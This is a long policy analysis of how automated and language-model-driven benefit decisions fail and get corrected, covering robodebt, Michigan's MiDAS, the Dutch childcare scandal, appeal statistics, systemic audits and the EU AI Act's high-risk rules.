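Since October 2024 Australia has had a new Administrative Review Tribunal, whose rules are a direct response to robodebt. It can publish important first-tier decisions without people's names, and a new panel issues rulings that other members must take into account. The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic issues that appear in its cases. The ministers and agencies then have three months to tell the Administrative Review Council, a revived advisory body, what they will do.

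*Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026), a paper by the tribunal's president, describes the two notices issued by July 2026. The first arose when the Department of Social Services declined to follow a tribunal ruling on how to assign earnings to fortnights. This resembled robodebt, but the department had appealed openly and, according to Carney, had paused recovery of the affected debts. In 2026 the High Court upheld the department's reading of the law. If agencies had to apply every tribunal ruling immediately, the department would have had to apply a mistaken reading to everyone. A better minimum is that an agency must either follow a ruling or appeal it promptly and publicly, and pause debt recovery until the appeal is decided.

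The second notice concerns software that takes people's tax refunds to repay family benefit debts, without anyone checking whether they need the money for food or have already agreed to repay in installments. A member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed the pattern. Both agencies involved argue that taking the refund is not a reviewable decision, so one of the obstacles from robodebt remains after the reforms. The Council opened an inquiry in November 2025 and had not finished it by the end of July 2026.

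Two notices is a small number for a tribunal that completes more than 65,000 cases a year, and a serious problem has already gone undetected despite the new powers. Australia automatically suspends unemployment payments when people appear to miss appointments or other obligations, and can eventually cancel them. Parliament had changed the law so that a decision-maker must consider a person's circumstances before imposing the harshest penalties, but nobody reprogrammed the system to match. The Ombudsman reported this in August 2025, and Carney points out that the tribunal had not detected it. Cancellations were rare, at around 50 a quarter, but the system suspended payments to 194,670 people in one quarter, and even a short suspension can leave someone without money for food or rent.

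The new tribunal had also published only 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025, although it had completed 4,358 such cases by the end of June. Its second-tier hearings in these cases are no longer public, so the public now relies on the rulings the tribunal chooses to release.

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission recommended one that would require a clear path to review, plain explanations, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government consulted on a law in late 2024 and, as Carney reports, committed in July 2026 to developing a framework. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes a bill that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced in September to require transparency, human oversight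 and rights of review. A change to privacy law that takes effect on December 10, 2026 will require agencies to disclose that programs use personal information in important decisions, but not to explain how the programs work.

Automation is going ahead before the framework is in place. In June 2026 parliament debated a bill that, according to UTS (2026), would let computers make even discretionary decisions about a person's support under the national disability insurance scheme. The agency that runs the scheme has already tried using Microsoft Copilot, a language-model assistant, to draft participants' budgets.

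### Michigan: accusations that people never saw

People pursued under Robodebt usually knew that the department wanted money, but many people accused of fraud in Michigan did not know they had been accused. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between the records of claimants and employers and could find someone guilty of fraud with no official involved. It worked mainly by fixed rules, although Martin and colleagues call it "AI-driven". MiDAS falsely accused thousands of people, some of whom reported fines as high as $100,000. When the agency rechecked 22,427 of the automatic fraud findings, it concluded that about 93 percent were wrong.

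In later lawsuits, workers described how the notices had failed. MiDAS put a questionnaire in the person's online account, often long after the person had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. Anyone who saw it had ten days to answer multiple-choice questions, including whether they had intentionally given false information. The form might not identify the fact in dispute. If the person did not answer in time, the system recorded fraud. The agency also sent letters to old addresses. Some people first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed.

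A better tribunal could not have helped a person in that position. In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), a federal appeals court allowed the workers' due process claims to proceed, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action. As in Australia, an effective remedy came from lawyers suing on behalf of many people after most of the harm was done.

### The Netherlands: a court that agreed with the agency

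Dutch parents received a benefit toward the cost of childcare and paid the rest themselves. The tax authority, which ran the benefit, treated the entitlement as all or nothing. For example, if childcare cost a family €10,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, the authority demanded back the full €9,000 when the parents could prove payment of only €800 of their €1,000 share. It also used a risk score to choose which applications to check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score.

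Parents could appeal, and some cases reached the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes. For years that court held that the statute left the authority no choice, and lower courts mostly followed. In October 2019 it reversed its position, ruling that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion to what the parents had failed to pay, and that it had to consider whether a demand was excessive. The court later acknowledged keeping to the strict reading for too long. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

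Australia's reforms would not have fixed the Dutch problem. They make tribunal rulings more public and harder for agencies to ignore, but the leading Dutch rulings were already public and the authority followed them. An appeal system that quickly spreads the top court's view will do so even when that view is harsh. The remedy had to come from judges willing to reconsider their own case law, and from journalists and members of parliament who kept asking about the results.

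According to research Carney cites, the Dutch showed more remorse and determination to reform than Australia did. One proposed explanation is that the Dutch affair hit families from all walks of life, while robodebt's victims were mainly unemployed. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the Dutch affair hit families with a migration background especially hard.

### What changes when a language model decides

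These schemes failed in several distinct ways, and replacing their rules with a language model would affect each failure differently.

| Fault | Main example | Likely effect of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong method for everyone | Robodebt | Fewer crude mistakes, but shared errors that are harder to recognize |
| The person must disprove the claim | Robodebt | The same, unless the agency uses the model to investigate |
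| No final decision to appeal | Robodebt | The same, unless the law treats the output as a decision |
| Rulings that affect only one case | Robodebt | Worse, because each error can look like a one-off |
| Notices that never arrive | Michigan | The same |
| Notices that people cannot understand | Michigan | Better |
| A harsh reading that the top court accepts | The Netherlands | The same or worse, with fewer officials to object |

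A language model could help most with the burden of proof. A current model given the file in the A$26,000 example would probably notice that the person had no job in the second half of the year. It could also read old payslips or draft a letter asking the employer for dates, in seconds and for very little money. Robodebt saved money by dropping the investigation that officials used to do. An agency with a language model would have much less excuse for making the recipient do that work, though it might still prefer to.

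Replacing officials with a model matters because some officials had objected to Robodebt. Carney told The Canberra Times that the Commission's report showed middle-level public servants trying to act on the legal concerns and their superiors blocking them. The Commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems with new programs. A model applies a harsh instruction to a thousand families without complaining to a manager or a journalist. An agency could tell it to flag results that seem unfair, but someone would have to read the flags and take them seriously.

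The greatest difference is how easily anyone could recognize the error. The department had not labeled its robodebt cases, so staff had to search the files by hand to count for the Commission those that had reached the tribunal. They looked for identical earnings fortnight after fortnight, which hardly any real client would have. The search was laborious, but it was possible because the formula left the same trace every time.

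A language model might leave no such trace. Suppose an agency instructs it to estimate missing earnings "from the best available evidence". In one case it spreads the yearly total evenly, giving the reason that the work appears to have been regular. In another it treats a loan from a relative as wages because the money arrived on a Friday. In a third, much like the first, it accepts the claimant's account and finds no debt. A tribunal member who overturned the first two decisions would see two ordinary disagreements about evidence, each with sensible-looking reasons. Neither decision letter would reveal that the model tends to assume income when records are missing, and the third case would seem to be evidence against such a tendency.

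This would also make a case like Amato's harder to win. Averaging was unlawful for one reason that applied to hundreds of thousands of debts, so the government could not concede Amato's case and plausibly defend the other debts. If a model's mistakes are about facts and vary from file to file, a court may find no single point of law to decide, and the members of a class action may have trouble showing that they share a complaint. Carney imagines two successors to robodebt, one otherwise identical but lawful and one that uses a sophisticated machine-learning or language model, and doubts that the accountability system of the time would have ended either without a change of government. That is speculation, but robodebt lasted for years despite a plain legal flaw.

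Publishing the business rules, as the Commission recommended, would have let anyone with basic arithmetic see that the scheme used averaging. If a language model were instead told to use the best available evidence, publishing that instruction would reveal no fault, because the instruction is lawful.

Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system. Robodebt shows that a low rate does not mean a system is sound. The share of appeals that the department lost was a far better warning, and the department could have calculated it at any time. When a language model made the decision, appeal bodies should also record the kind of mistake they found. If the agency has kept a proper record of each decision, someone who suspects a common cause could then retrieve all the decisions made under the same instructions,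 without searching the files by hand as the Commission's staff had to.

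## What individual appeals miss, and review of the whole system

Even a tribunal that records every mistake it finds will see only the refusals that people appeal. A short formula shows how many it misses:

wrongful refusals left standing = W × (1 − a × r)

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 5,000 claims in a year, 10 percent of those people appeal, and 80 percent of their appeals succeed. The tribunal corrects 400 refusals, and the other 4,600 people go without money they are legally entitled to.

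| Change | Wrongful refusals left standing |
|---|---|
| None | 4,600 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 4,500 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 4,200 |
| The agency makes half as many wrongful refusals | 2,300 |

Doubling appeals is better than halving errors only if appeals already correct more than a third of wrongful refusals. If 80 percent of appeals by wrongly refused people succeed, about 42 percent of those people would already have to appeal. But halving errors may be much harder, since it may require better evidence from employers, while a clearer letter might double appeals at almost no cost.

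### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The best recent figures on how many people appeal come from Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. It covers more than half of the people in Medicare, and nearly all of them need advance approval for some treatments. In 2024, insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests for approval, or 7.7 percent, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. About 3.7 million refusals stood. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate those cases, so they can't show how AI affects refusals or appeals.

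KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 percent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 percent of the refusals that people appealed. The drop in the reversal rate from 80.7 percent is not evidence of a trend, because the 2025 figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

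None of these percentages can go straight into the formula. The 11.5 percent is a share of all refusals, right and wrong, while *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal. The value of *a* is probably higher, since people with good cases have more reason to appeal.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The share of appealed refusals that insurers reverse can be much higher than the share of all refusals that are wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 250 refusals that large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts read the files and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that people appealed.

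The two figures give a rough estimate of how many wrongful refusals appeals missed. People appealed 7.5 percent of refusals in 2019. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong, people appealed 75, and insurers reversed about 60. If every reversal corrected one of the 130, 70 wrongful refusals (54 percent) stood. If wrongly refused patients were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, only about 10 of them appealed, and at least 120 wrongful refusals stood. The true number was probably between those extremes, although the 13 percent comes from a sample of 250 and has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

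Without an audit, the range is much wider. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's latest figures for care after a hospital stay:

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
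| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Out of 1,000 refusals to cover a nursing facility, patients appealed 180 and won 171. If the other 820 refusals were all correct, 17 percent of the total were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 95 percent of the total were wrong. The reversal rate on appeal is 95 percent in both cases.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, either, because a doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal. KFF also suggests that an insurer may prefer to reverse a refusal because a Medicare Advantage appeal that it rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. In two other insurance markets without that automatic step, the largest insurers reversed only 47 and 43 percent of appealed refusals.

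A low reversal rate can mislead in the opposite direction. The reviewer may share the first decision-maker's mistake, as the Dutch courts did for years with childcare benefits. An agency that used the same model for first decisions and for reconsideration could have a reversal rate near zero despite a high error rate.

### Complaints against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a right to complain on a much larger scale. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, which often happens automatically, the user can complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from deciding them solely by automated means. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users complained about 165 million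 decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the largest platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their original decisions in 39.1 percent of these cases. Having a person spend two minutes on each complaint would have taken about 1,700 full-time staff, which these companies could afford. But the Digital Services Act requires only human supervision, which could mean much less than two minutes per complaint.

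A user whose complaint to the platform fails can go to an independent dispute body. Users submitted 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 1,800 failed complaints. The dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases, 85.5 percent of them against the platform. Other counts give lower rates. The Commission reports 52 percent for closed cases in the first half of 2025. *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, gives about three-quarters for the year to September 2026, counting only disputes in which the centre could review the content.

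There is good reason to doubt the blog's claim that the platforms' reversal rate is the closest thing to "a self-graded error rate". By the blog's own figures, the shopping platform SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5 percent of the complaints it ruled on and YouTube in 9.6 percent, but this doesn't show that YouTube's first decisions were ten times better. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, so it may receive many of them or be stricter with people who complain.

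How dispute bodies are paid may also affect their decisions. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report that all eleven bodies are currently free for users and that platforms pay the fees regardless of who wins. They argue that the fees reward quantity, although the system was meant to reward quality. A body that depends on users to bring disputes has some reason to find in their favor. On December 4, 2026, the Commission asked for evidence on how both complaint stages are working (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

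### One mistake in every file

The formula treats wrongful refusals as separate events, but many of them may have the same cause. Suppose 10,000 claims depend on one unclear clause. If 100 officials decide 100 claims each, and each official has an independent 20 percent chance of misreading the clause, about 2,000 decisions will be wrong, and the total will nearly always be between 1,000 and 3,000. If a single model has the same 20 percent chance of misreading the clause and applies its reading to every claim, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 2,000, but there is an 80 percent chance that none will be wrong and a 20 percent chance that all 10,000 will be.

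Human mistakes also partly offset each other. One official refuses valid claims and another grants invalid ones, so the total the agency pays may be about right. This protects the agency's budget but doesn't help a claimant whose valid claim was refused. Differences between officials help claimants mainly by making mistakes visible, because when two people with the same facts get different answers, one of them asks why.

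*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Social Security Administration, where about 1,500 judges hear disability appeals. Researchers found in the 1970s that the judges' decisions varied widely, apparently for subjective reasons, and the differences persist. A successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 over a lifetime, so a large sum can depend on which judge hears the appeal.

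People can share errors too, if their manual is wrong or they all work for the same contractor. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, found that a single contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests for a skilled nursing facility. It refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent at insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. A weakness in naviHealth's training or criteria could have affected half of all such requests.

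When many cases share the same error, one correction can repair them all. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 wrongful refusals in the first example came from one bad instruction to a model. At the same rates of appeal and success, about 240 of these people would win, giving the tribunal ample evidence of the problem. If the agency only pays the winners, 4,600 of the 5,000 wrongful refusals still stand. If it also traces the 240 reversals to the instruction, corrects it and reopens every affected case, 1,840 remain. If 100 officials had made the decisions instead, the agency would have to find and retrain each one who had misread the rule. However, an ordinary appeal doesn't require anyone to look for a common cause.

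### Due process as management

Looking for common causes is part of systemic review, which examines how a decision system performs over many cases and has the power to correct them together. Jerry Mashaw, the critic of the Mathews test, proposed such review in 1974 as a managerial version of due process. He wanted welfare agencies to secure accuracy, fairness and speed mainly through systematic quality control, instead of relying on individual claimants to enforce their rights in court. An agency with such a system checks samples of its own decisions, finds the causes of errors and changes its instructions or training.

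*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies Mashaw's idea to AI in American benefits agencies. Its constitutional argument starts from the Mathews test, which requires weighing the risk of a wrongful loss. An agency that has never measured its system's error rate doesn't know that risk, so it cannot apply the test. The paper concludes that adopting an AI system without evaluating it probably violates due process if the system meaningfully affects who receives benefits.

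They add that appeals and lawsuits cannot fill the gap. Appeals probably do little to make the whole system more accurate, and courts see only a few claimants and know little about running a benefits program. In the federal lawsuit over Michigan's fraud software, the judges refused to let the workers sue as a class because their situations differed, which left four plaintiffs. The case then depended largely on the wording of the notices those four had received. The court never examined how the agency had designed and supervised the software, or how a better system would have worked.

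This argument goes further than the courts have, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the main cases do not require agencies to evaluate whole systems. Still, the argument is convincing as an account of what the Mathews test needs to work, since even the two sides in Mathews could not agree on an error rate.

Ho and colleagues take seriously the objection that nobody evaluates the human systems that AI replaces. A duty to test only the AI would favor slow and inaccurate offices over attempts to improve them. Missouri's food stamp agency did not automate, and people lost benefits for missing interviews that it had too few staff to schedule. A federal court found that this process had failed them and ordered monitoring of the agency's performance. Ho and colleagues reply that the amount of testing should depend on the risk, that small pilots should need less of it, and that an agency with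 no figures on its staff's performance could collect them while it tries out the AI. A simpler answer is to audit both the staff and the AI, since a wrongly refused claimant loses the same money either way.

### Random audits and focused reviews

Government offices have run this kind of check for decades. In 1978, a congressional committee asked Congress's audit office to find out whether the tax agency's telephone staff gave correct answers. The first audit found 87 percent of the answers correct. The tax agency disputed the auditors' methods and built its own testing system in 1988. The agency now records calls and reviews a random sample. In recent years, about nine in ten answers on tax law have been correct.

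The tax agency also tried software that showed staff which questions to ask callers, and early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. But auditors found that the trial had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the agency had tested it better. An audit of a language model would have the same problem if it tested only the model's drafts, because the decision a claimant receives also depends on the official who signs it.

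Testing a model before launch is not enough, as a case in Wisconsin shows. In late 2020, the state began using a machine-learning model to clear a backlog of unemployment claims. The model could release a payment or leave the claim for a person to decide, but it could not refuse a claim. A senior official later said that the model "made no mistakes". State auditors found that the agency had tested the model only at the start, and that the model's projected weekly error rate had ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent. It is unclear whether staff would have done better. Appeals would have been a poor check on this model, because people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal.

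A benefits agency could draw 400 of its model's refusals at random every quarter and ask experts to decide them without seeing the model's answer. If the experts found that 5 percent were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 7 percent. A sample of this size is precise enough to tell a good system from a bad one, but it can miss a rare mistake. An error that affects one refusal in 1,000 would not appear in about two-thirds of such samples, but it would harm 100 people in a caseload of 100,000 refusals.

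Appeals are better than random audits at finding rare mistakes, because people harmed by the mistakes come forward. The Social Security Administration's appeals office has used appeals this way. According to Glaze and colleagues, its staff recorded in a standard form why the office and the federal courts had sent cases back, then charted which errors were common in which hearing offices. The charts led to focused reviews of particular problems, new training and hundreds of changes to the procedural manual. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent, and many probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result. An agency that uses a model should run random audits to measure how many refusals are wrong, and use appeals to help decide where to look for errors.

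### Publishing the results of appeals

Outsiders can press an agency to investigate only if they can see the figures. Under a 2024 federal rule, many American health insurers must publish the percentage of requests they refuse and the percentage of non-urgent requests they approve after an appeal. The first figures were due by March 31, 2026, and KFF found them hard to use. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a success rate of zero may mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. They also don't have to report treatments separately, so a combined figure could hide the difference between nursing facilities, where 95 percent of appeals succeed, and long-term care hospitals, where 36 percent do. EU platforms' reports have a similar gap. Google Search, for example, reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

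A useful report from a benefits agency would give the number of refusals, appeals and reversals for each kind of decision, along with the reasons for the reversals. It should also break down the figures by model version and contractor. The inspector general could make its finding about naviHealth only because its staff had data on who had handled each request, and it has asked the agency that runs Medicare to collect such data regularly.

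Publishing reversal rates carries a risk, because an agency can lower its rate without improving its decisions. It can fight harder on appeal, or settle strong cases before they count as reversals. Publishing random audit results alongside the appeal figures would make both tactics less useful.

### Reopening similar cases and suing as a group

Finding a shared error helps past claimants only if the agency goes back to their files. Agencies often have the power to do this, as Nevada's does, but that power doesn't oblige them to. In 2018, after the High Court struck down a rule that disadvantaged people with psychological distress, the British government agreed to review about 1.6 million claims for a disability benefit. Under British law, though, when a tribunal or court finds that officials have misread the law, other claimants can generally recover benefits only for the period from that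 ruling onward.

The usual arguments against a duty to reopen cases are that officials would have to read thousands of old files and that an agency needs to be able to treat its decisions as final. The first argument is much weaker when a model made the decisions, because an agency that has kept proper records can find every refusal made under the faulty instruction and run those files again with the corrected one, several times each. Officials would then need to read only the files where the result changes or is close, plus a random sample of the others. Finality is a better reason for letting people keep money they were wrongly granted under the old instruction, since they have probably spent it, than for withholding money from people who were wrongly refused.

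A sensible duty would therefore begin when an appeal body finds a cause of error that could affect other people. The agency would have a fixed time to look for similar cases, correct them without waiting for anyone to apply, and publish how many it found. It could still appeal the ruling first.

Group claims are a fallback when an agency refuses to review its own system. They spread the cost of lawyers and experts over many people, and a court can order changes to the whole system, as the Missouri court did. The main obstacle is showing that the members have the same complaint. Michigan's federal plaintiffs could not show this, although workers who sued in the state's own courts had less trouble. For people refused by a language model, the best evidence of a common complaint may be that their cases were decided with the same instructions and model version, even if their letters gave very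 different reasons. A court could order the agency to disclose those records before ruling on whether the claimants can sue together.

### Good averages and the person refused

The most serious objection to systemic review is that a good average does not help the people whose cases were decided wrongly. If 98 percent of an agency's 100,000 refusals are correct, 2,000 people are still without money they are owed. Caputo's proposal that courts defer to audited systems has this weakness. An agency under pressure to save money might also use a good audit as a reason to make appeals harder. An error rate also doesn't measure whether people were treated with respect. Ho and colleagues accept that evaluation has to cover more than accuracy, including whether people understand their rights and can find their way through the process, but surveying claimants does not give each of them a hearing.

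The reply is that the people whom appeals miss are individuals too. In the opening example, 4,600 people had a right to appeal but got nothing from it, mostly because they never used it. An audit followed by a duty to reopen cases can identify many of them individually and pay them. This works best for errors that affect many cases. It does little for someone whose employer misreported one week's wages, because that mistake isn't part of a pattern and the audit will probably never select the file.

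If an agency's system improved until it made only 2,500 wrongful refusals, the formula shows that appeals at the same rates would still correct 200 of them. Without appeals, those 200 people would have no remedy, and the agency would lose its best source of information about rare mistakes. An audit can justify spending less on checking undisputed cases, but a reviewer still has to look at the file of anyone who disputes a refusal.

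## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk public uses

The European Union's AI Act regulates decision systems as a whole, much as product-safety law regulates machinery. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, those whose intended use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and others on the deployer, the body that uses it, such as a benefits agency. The Act doesn't create a right to appeal, but a person whose claim the agency refuses can use several of these duties in an appeal.

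### How a public use becomes high-risk

Most public uses that count as high-risk do so because they fall under Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control, including systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and complaints about the results. Point 8(a) covers systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and similar systems used in out-of-court dispute resolution.

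The wording of the list is brief, so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) work through examples:

| Point in Annex III | High-risk | Outside the strict duties |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a), public benefits | Recommending to a case handler whether to grant unemployment pay | Translating an application |
| 7(c), asylum, visas and residence | Assessing whether an applicant's story is plausible | Sorting documents into fixed folders |
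| 8(a), courts and dispute resolution | Drafting a judgment | Transcribing a hearing |

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the final version. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably use it as a starting point.

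Point 5(a) covers pensions, unemployment pay, housing and sickness benefits, and healthcare. It includes private companies that decide on an authority's behalf, as the vendors do in Medicare's pilot. Software that only flags applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, since a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The point does not cover tax relief, so a system that decided whether to waive interest on a tax debt, the question in Pintarich's case, would probably not be high-risk under it.

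A high-risk system remains high-risk even if an official approves every decision. The European Commission reasons that the classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, and an agency cannot avoid the others by pointing to the official who signs. This answers part of Green's complaint about oversight policies.

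The draft guidelines treat a search tool, a summarizer and a drafting tool as one system if together they influence a decision on someone's claim, so splitting the work between several programs would not avoid the high-risk rules. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because their classification depends partly on how the provider describes the intended use. If a provider presents its model as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as intended, even if a line in the terms of service excluded them. If the provider has clearly excluded such uses and an agency sets the model up to decide benefit claims anyway, the agency may take on the provider's duties. Officials who paste case files into a chatbot, as the staff who canceled the American humanities grants did with grant descriptions, could put their agency in that position.

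### Appeal bodies that are not courts

Point 8(a) applies to "judicial authorities", and the European Commission excludes administrative bodies that adjudicate, such as data protection and competition authorities. Whether an appeal body qualifies depends on whether it is established by law, permanent, independent and able to make binding decisions on disputes, not on its name. Some member states have special tribunals that qualify.

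The exclusion has limited effect on benefits appeals, because an appeal board inside a ministry is still a public authority, and a model that helps it reconsider a refused claim is still being used to evaluate eligibility. Point 5(a) should therefore apply. On this reasoning, Nevada's appeals tool would be high-risk in the EU, whatever the referee's legal status. Point 7(c) expressly covers complaints about asylum and visa decisions. The gap is in subjects that Annex III does not list, such as building permits, where a model could draft every ruling of an administrative appeal board without being high-risk.

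AI used in private dispute resolution is high-risk only if the outcome has legal effects for at least one party. That would include an AI arbitrator that drafts binding awards, but not a system that suggests a settlement both sides may reject.

### The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that appears in Annex III if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

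1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing a file.

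A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as health, reliability or financial situation.

The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits, because its answers shape the decision even though the handler remains responsible for it. A chatbot that reports facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt if the handler checks them. A tool can also be exempt if it finds general legal provisions without analyzing the case, or if it compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft has not addressed, without suggesting how to resolve them. The last example is useful for review because the judge forms a view before seeing the tool's output.

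The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, removed the requirement to include a short summary of the provider's grounds in the registration. Regulators can still request the full assessment. A claimant can find out from the database which of the four descriptions the provider relied on, but not why, and entries on migration and asylum systems are not public.

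### A summary that leaves out one sentence

The draft guidelines allow an exemption for a model that summarizes medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. Suppose a patient applies for paid night care, which the rules grant only to people with a documented risk of falling. The file contains 60 pages of reports, and one sentence on page 41 records three falls in a month. The model's summary mentions poor balance but leaves out the falls, and the handler refuses the claim.

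The European Commission justifies the exemption partly on the ground that the handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. At 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, reading all the reports takes 75 minutes. A handler who reads them all will probably find the falls, but the summary will have saved little time. A handler who reads only the passages that seem relevant from the summary will miss the falls, and the summary will have materially influenced the outcome, which an exempt system must not do.

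The draft is stricter about much simpler software. It exempts a tool that organizes an asylum file only if the tool leaves nothing out, a condition no summary can meet. The draft also allows an exemption for summaries of a conversation between a handler and an applicant. That example is more convincing because the handler was there and may notice what is missing.

A provider could reply that a system's risk class depends on its purpose, and that one bad summary is a defect that does not change the purpose. That is probably correct, but it makes the exemption depend on an instruction to officials. The provider assesses its own system before selling it, so it cannot know whether officials will follow the instruction, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many will not. As a result, the Act's duties on logs, oversight and explanation do not apply to the tool that left out the decisive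 fact in the patient's case.

The exemption would be safer if providers had to test for this mistake by putting decisive facts into sample files and measuring how often officials who used the summaries missed them. The exemption never covers profiling. If the system added to the summary that the patient could probably manage alone at night, it would be profiling the patient by evaluating their health, and so would be high-risk.

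### What the duties provide for an appeal

None of the Act's duties lets anyone decide the claim again. Six articles could still help a claimant, mainly by producing evidence:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system automatically logs events while it runs |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Trained people with authority oversee the system, the agency keeps the logs, and it tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
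| 27 | Public deployers and some private ones | The agency assesses the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
| 85 | Regulator | It takes account of complaints that someone has broken the Act |
| 86 | Deployer | The agency explains a decision to the person affected |

The logs under Article 12 are meant for spotting risks and monitoring the system, not for reconstructing an individual case. The article specifies a log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A benefits agency's log might therefore show that the model ran on a certain morning but omit its instructions, the documents it retrieved and its earlier drafts, which the delivery driver would need.

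Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Six months is too short for many appeals, and for a reopening period as long as Nevada's. The Act also gives the claimant no right to see the logs. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents kept under the Act. Since the amendment, they do so through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

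Articles 14 and 26 address two of the six conditions for meaningful review fairly directly: the overseer must have the power to override the output and the skill to judge it. Article 14 also requires providers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. But neither article sets a minimum time per file, requires independence from the first decision, or protects officials who often disagree with the model. The articles also don't require a person to look at every case. An agency might comply with only one official monitoring a screen of automatic refusals, although Article 22 of the GDPR could then give the claimant a right to human intervention.

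The assessment under Article 27 must describe the agency's human oversight and what it will do if the expected harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. Public bodies other than migration and police authorities must publish a summary of the findings. A claimant can then compare what the agency described with what happened. If the agency wrote that officials would read every file, but its records show an approval every two minutes, the assessment becomes evidence against it. However, the Act sets no standard for the complaints procedure, so an agency could accurately describe a poor one and still comply.

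A complaint under Article 85 goes to the market surveillance authority and must concern a breach of the Act. Whether the system complied with the Act does not determine whether the driver's refusal was correct. The authority can investigate and order the provider or agency to correct the system, so a complaint is a possible route to systemic review. But the authority cannot award anyone unemployment pay, and the Act does not oblige the agency to reopen earlier refusals after a correction.

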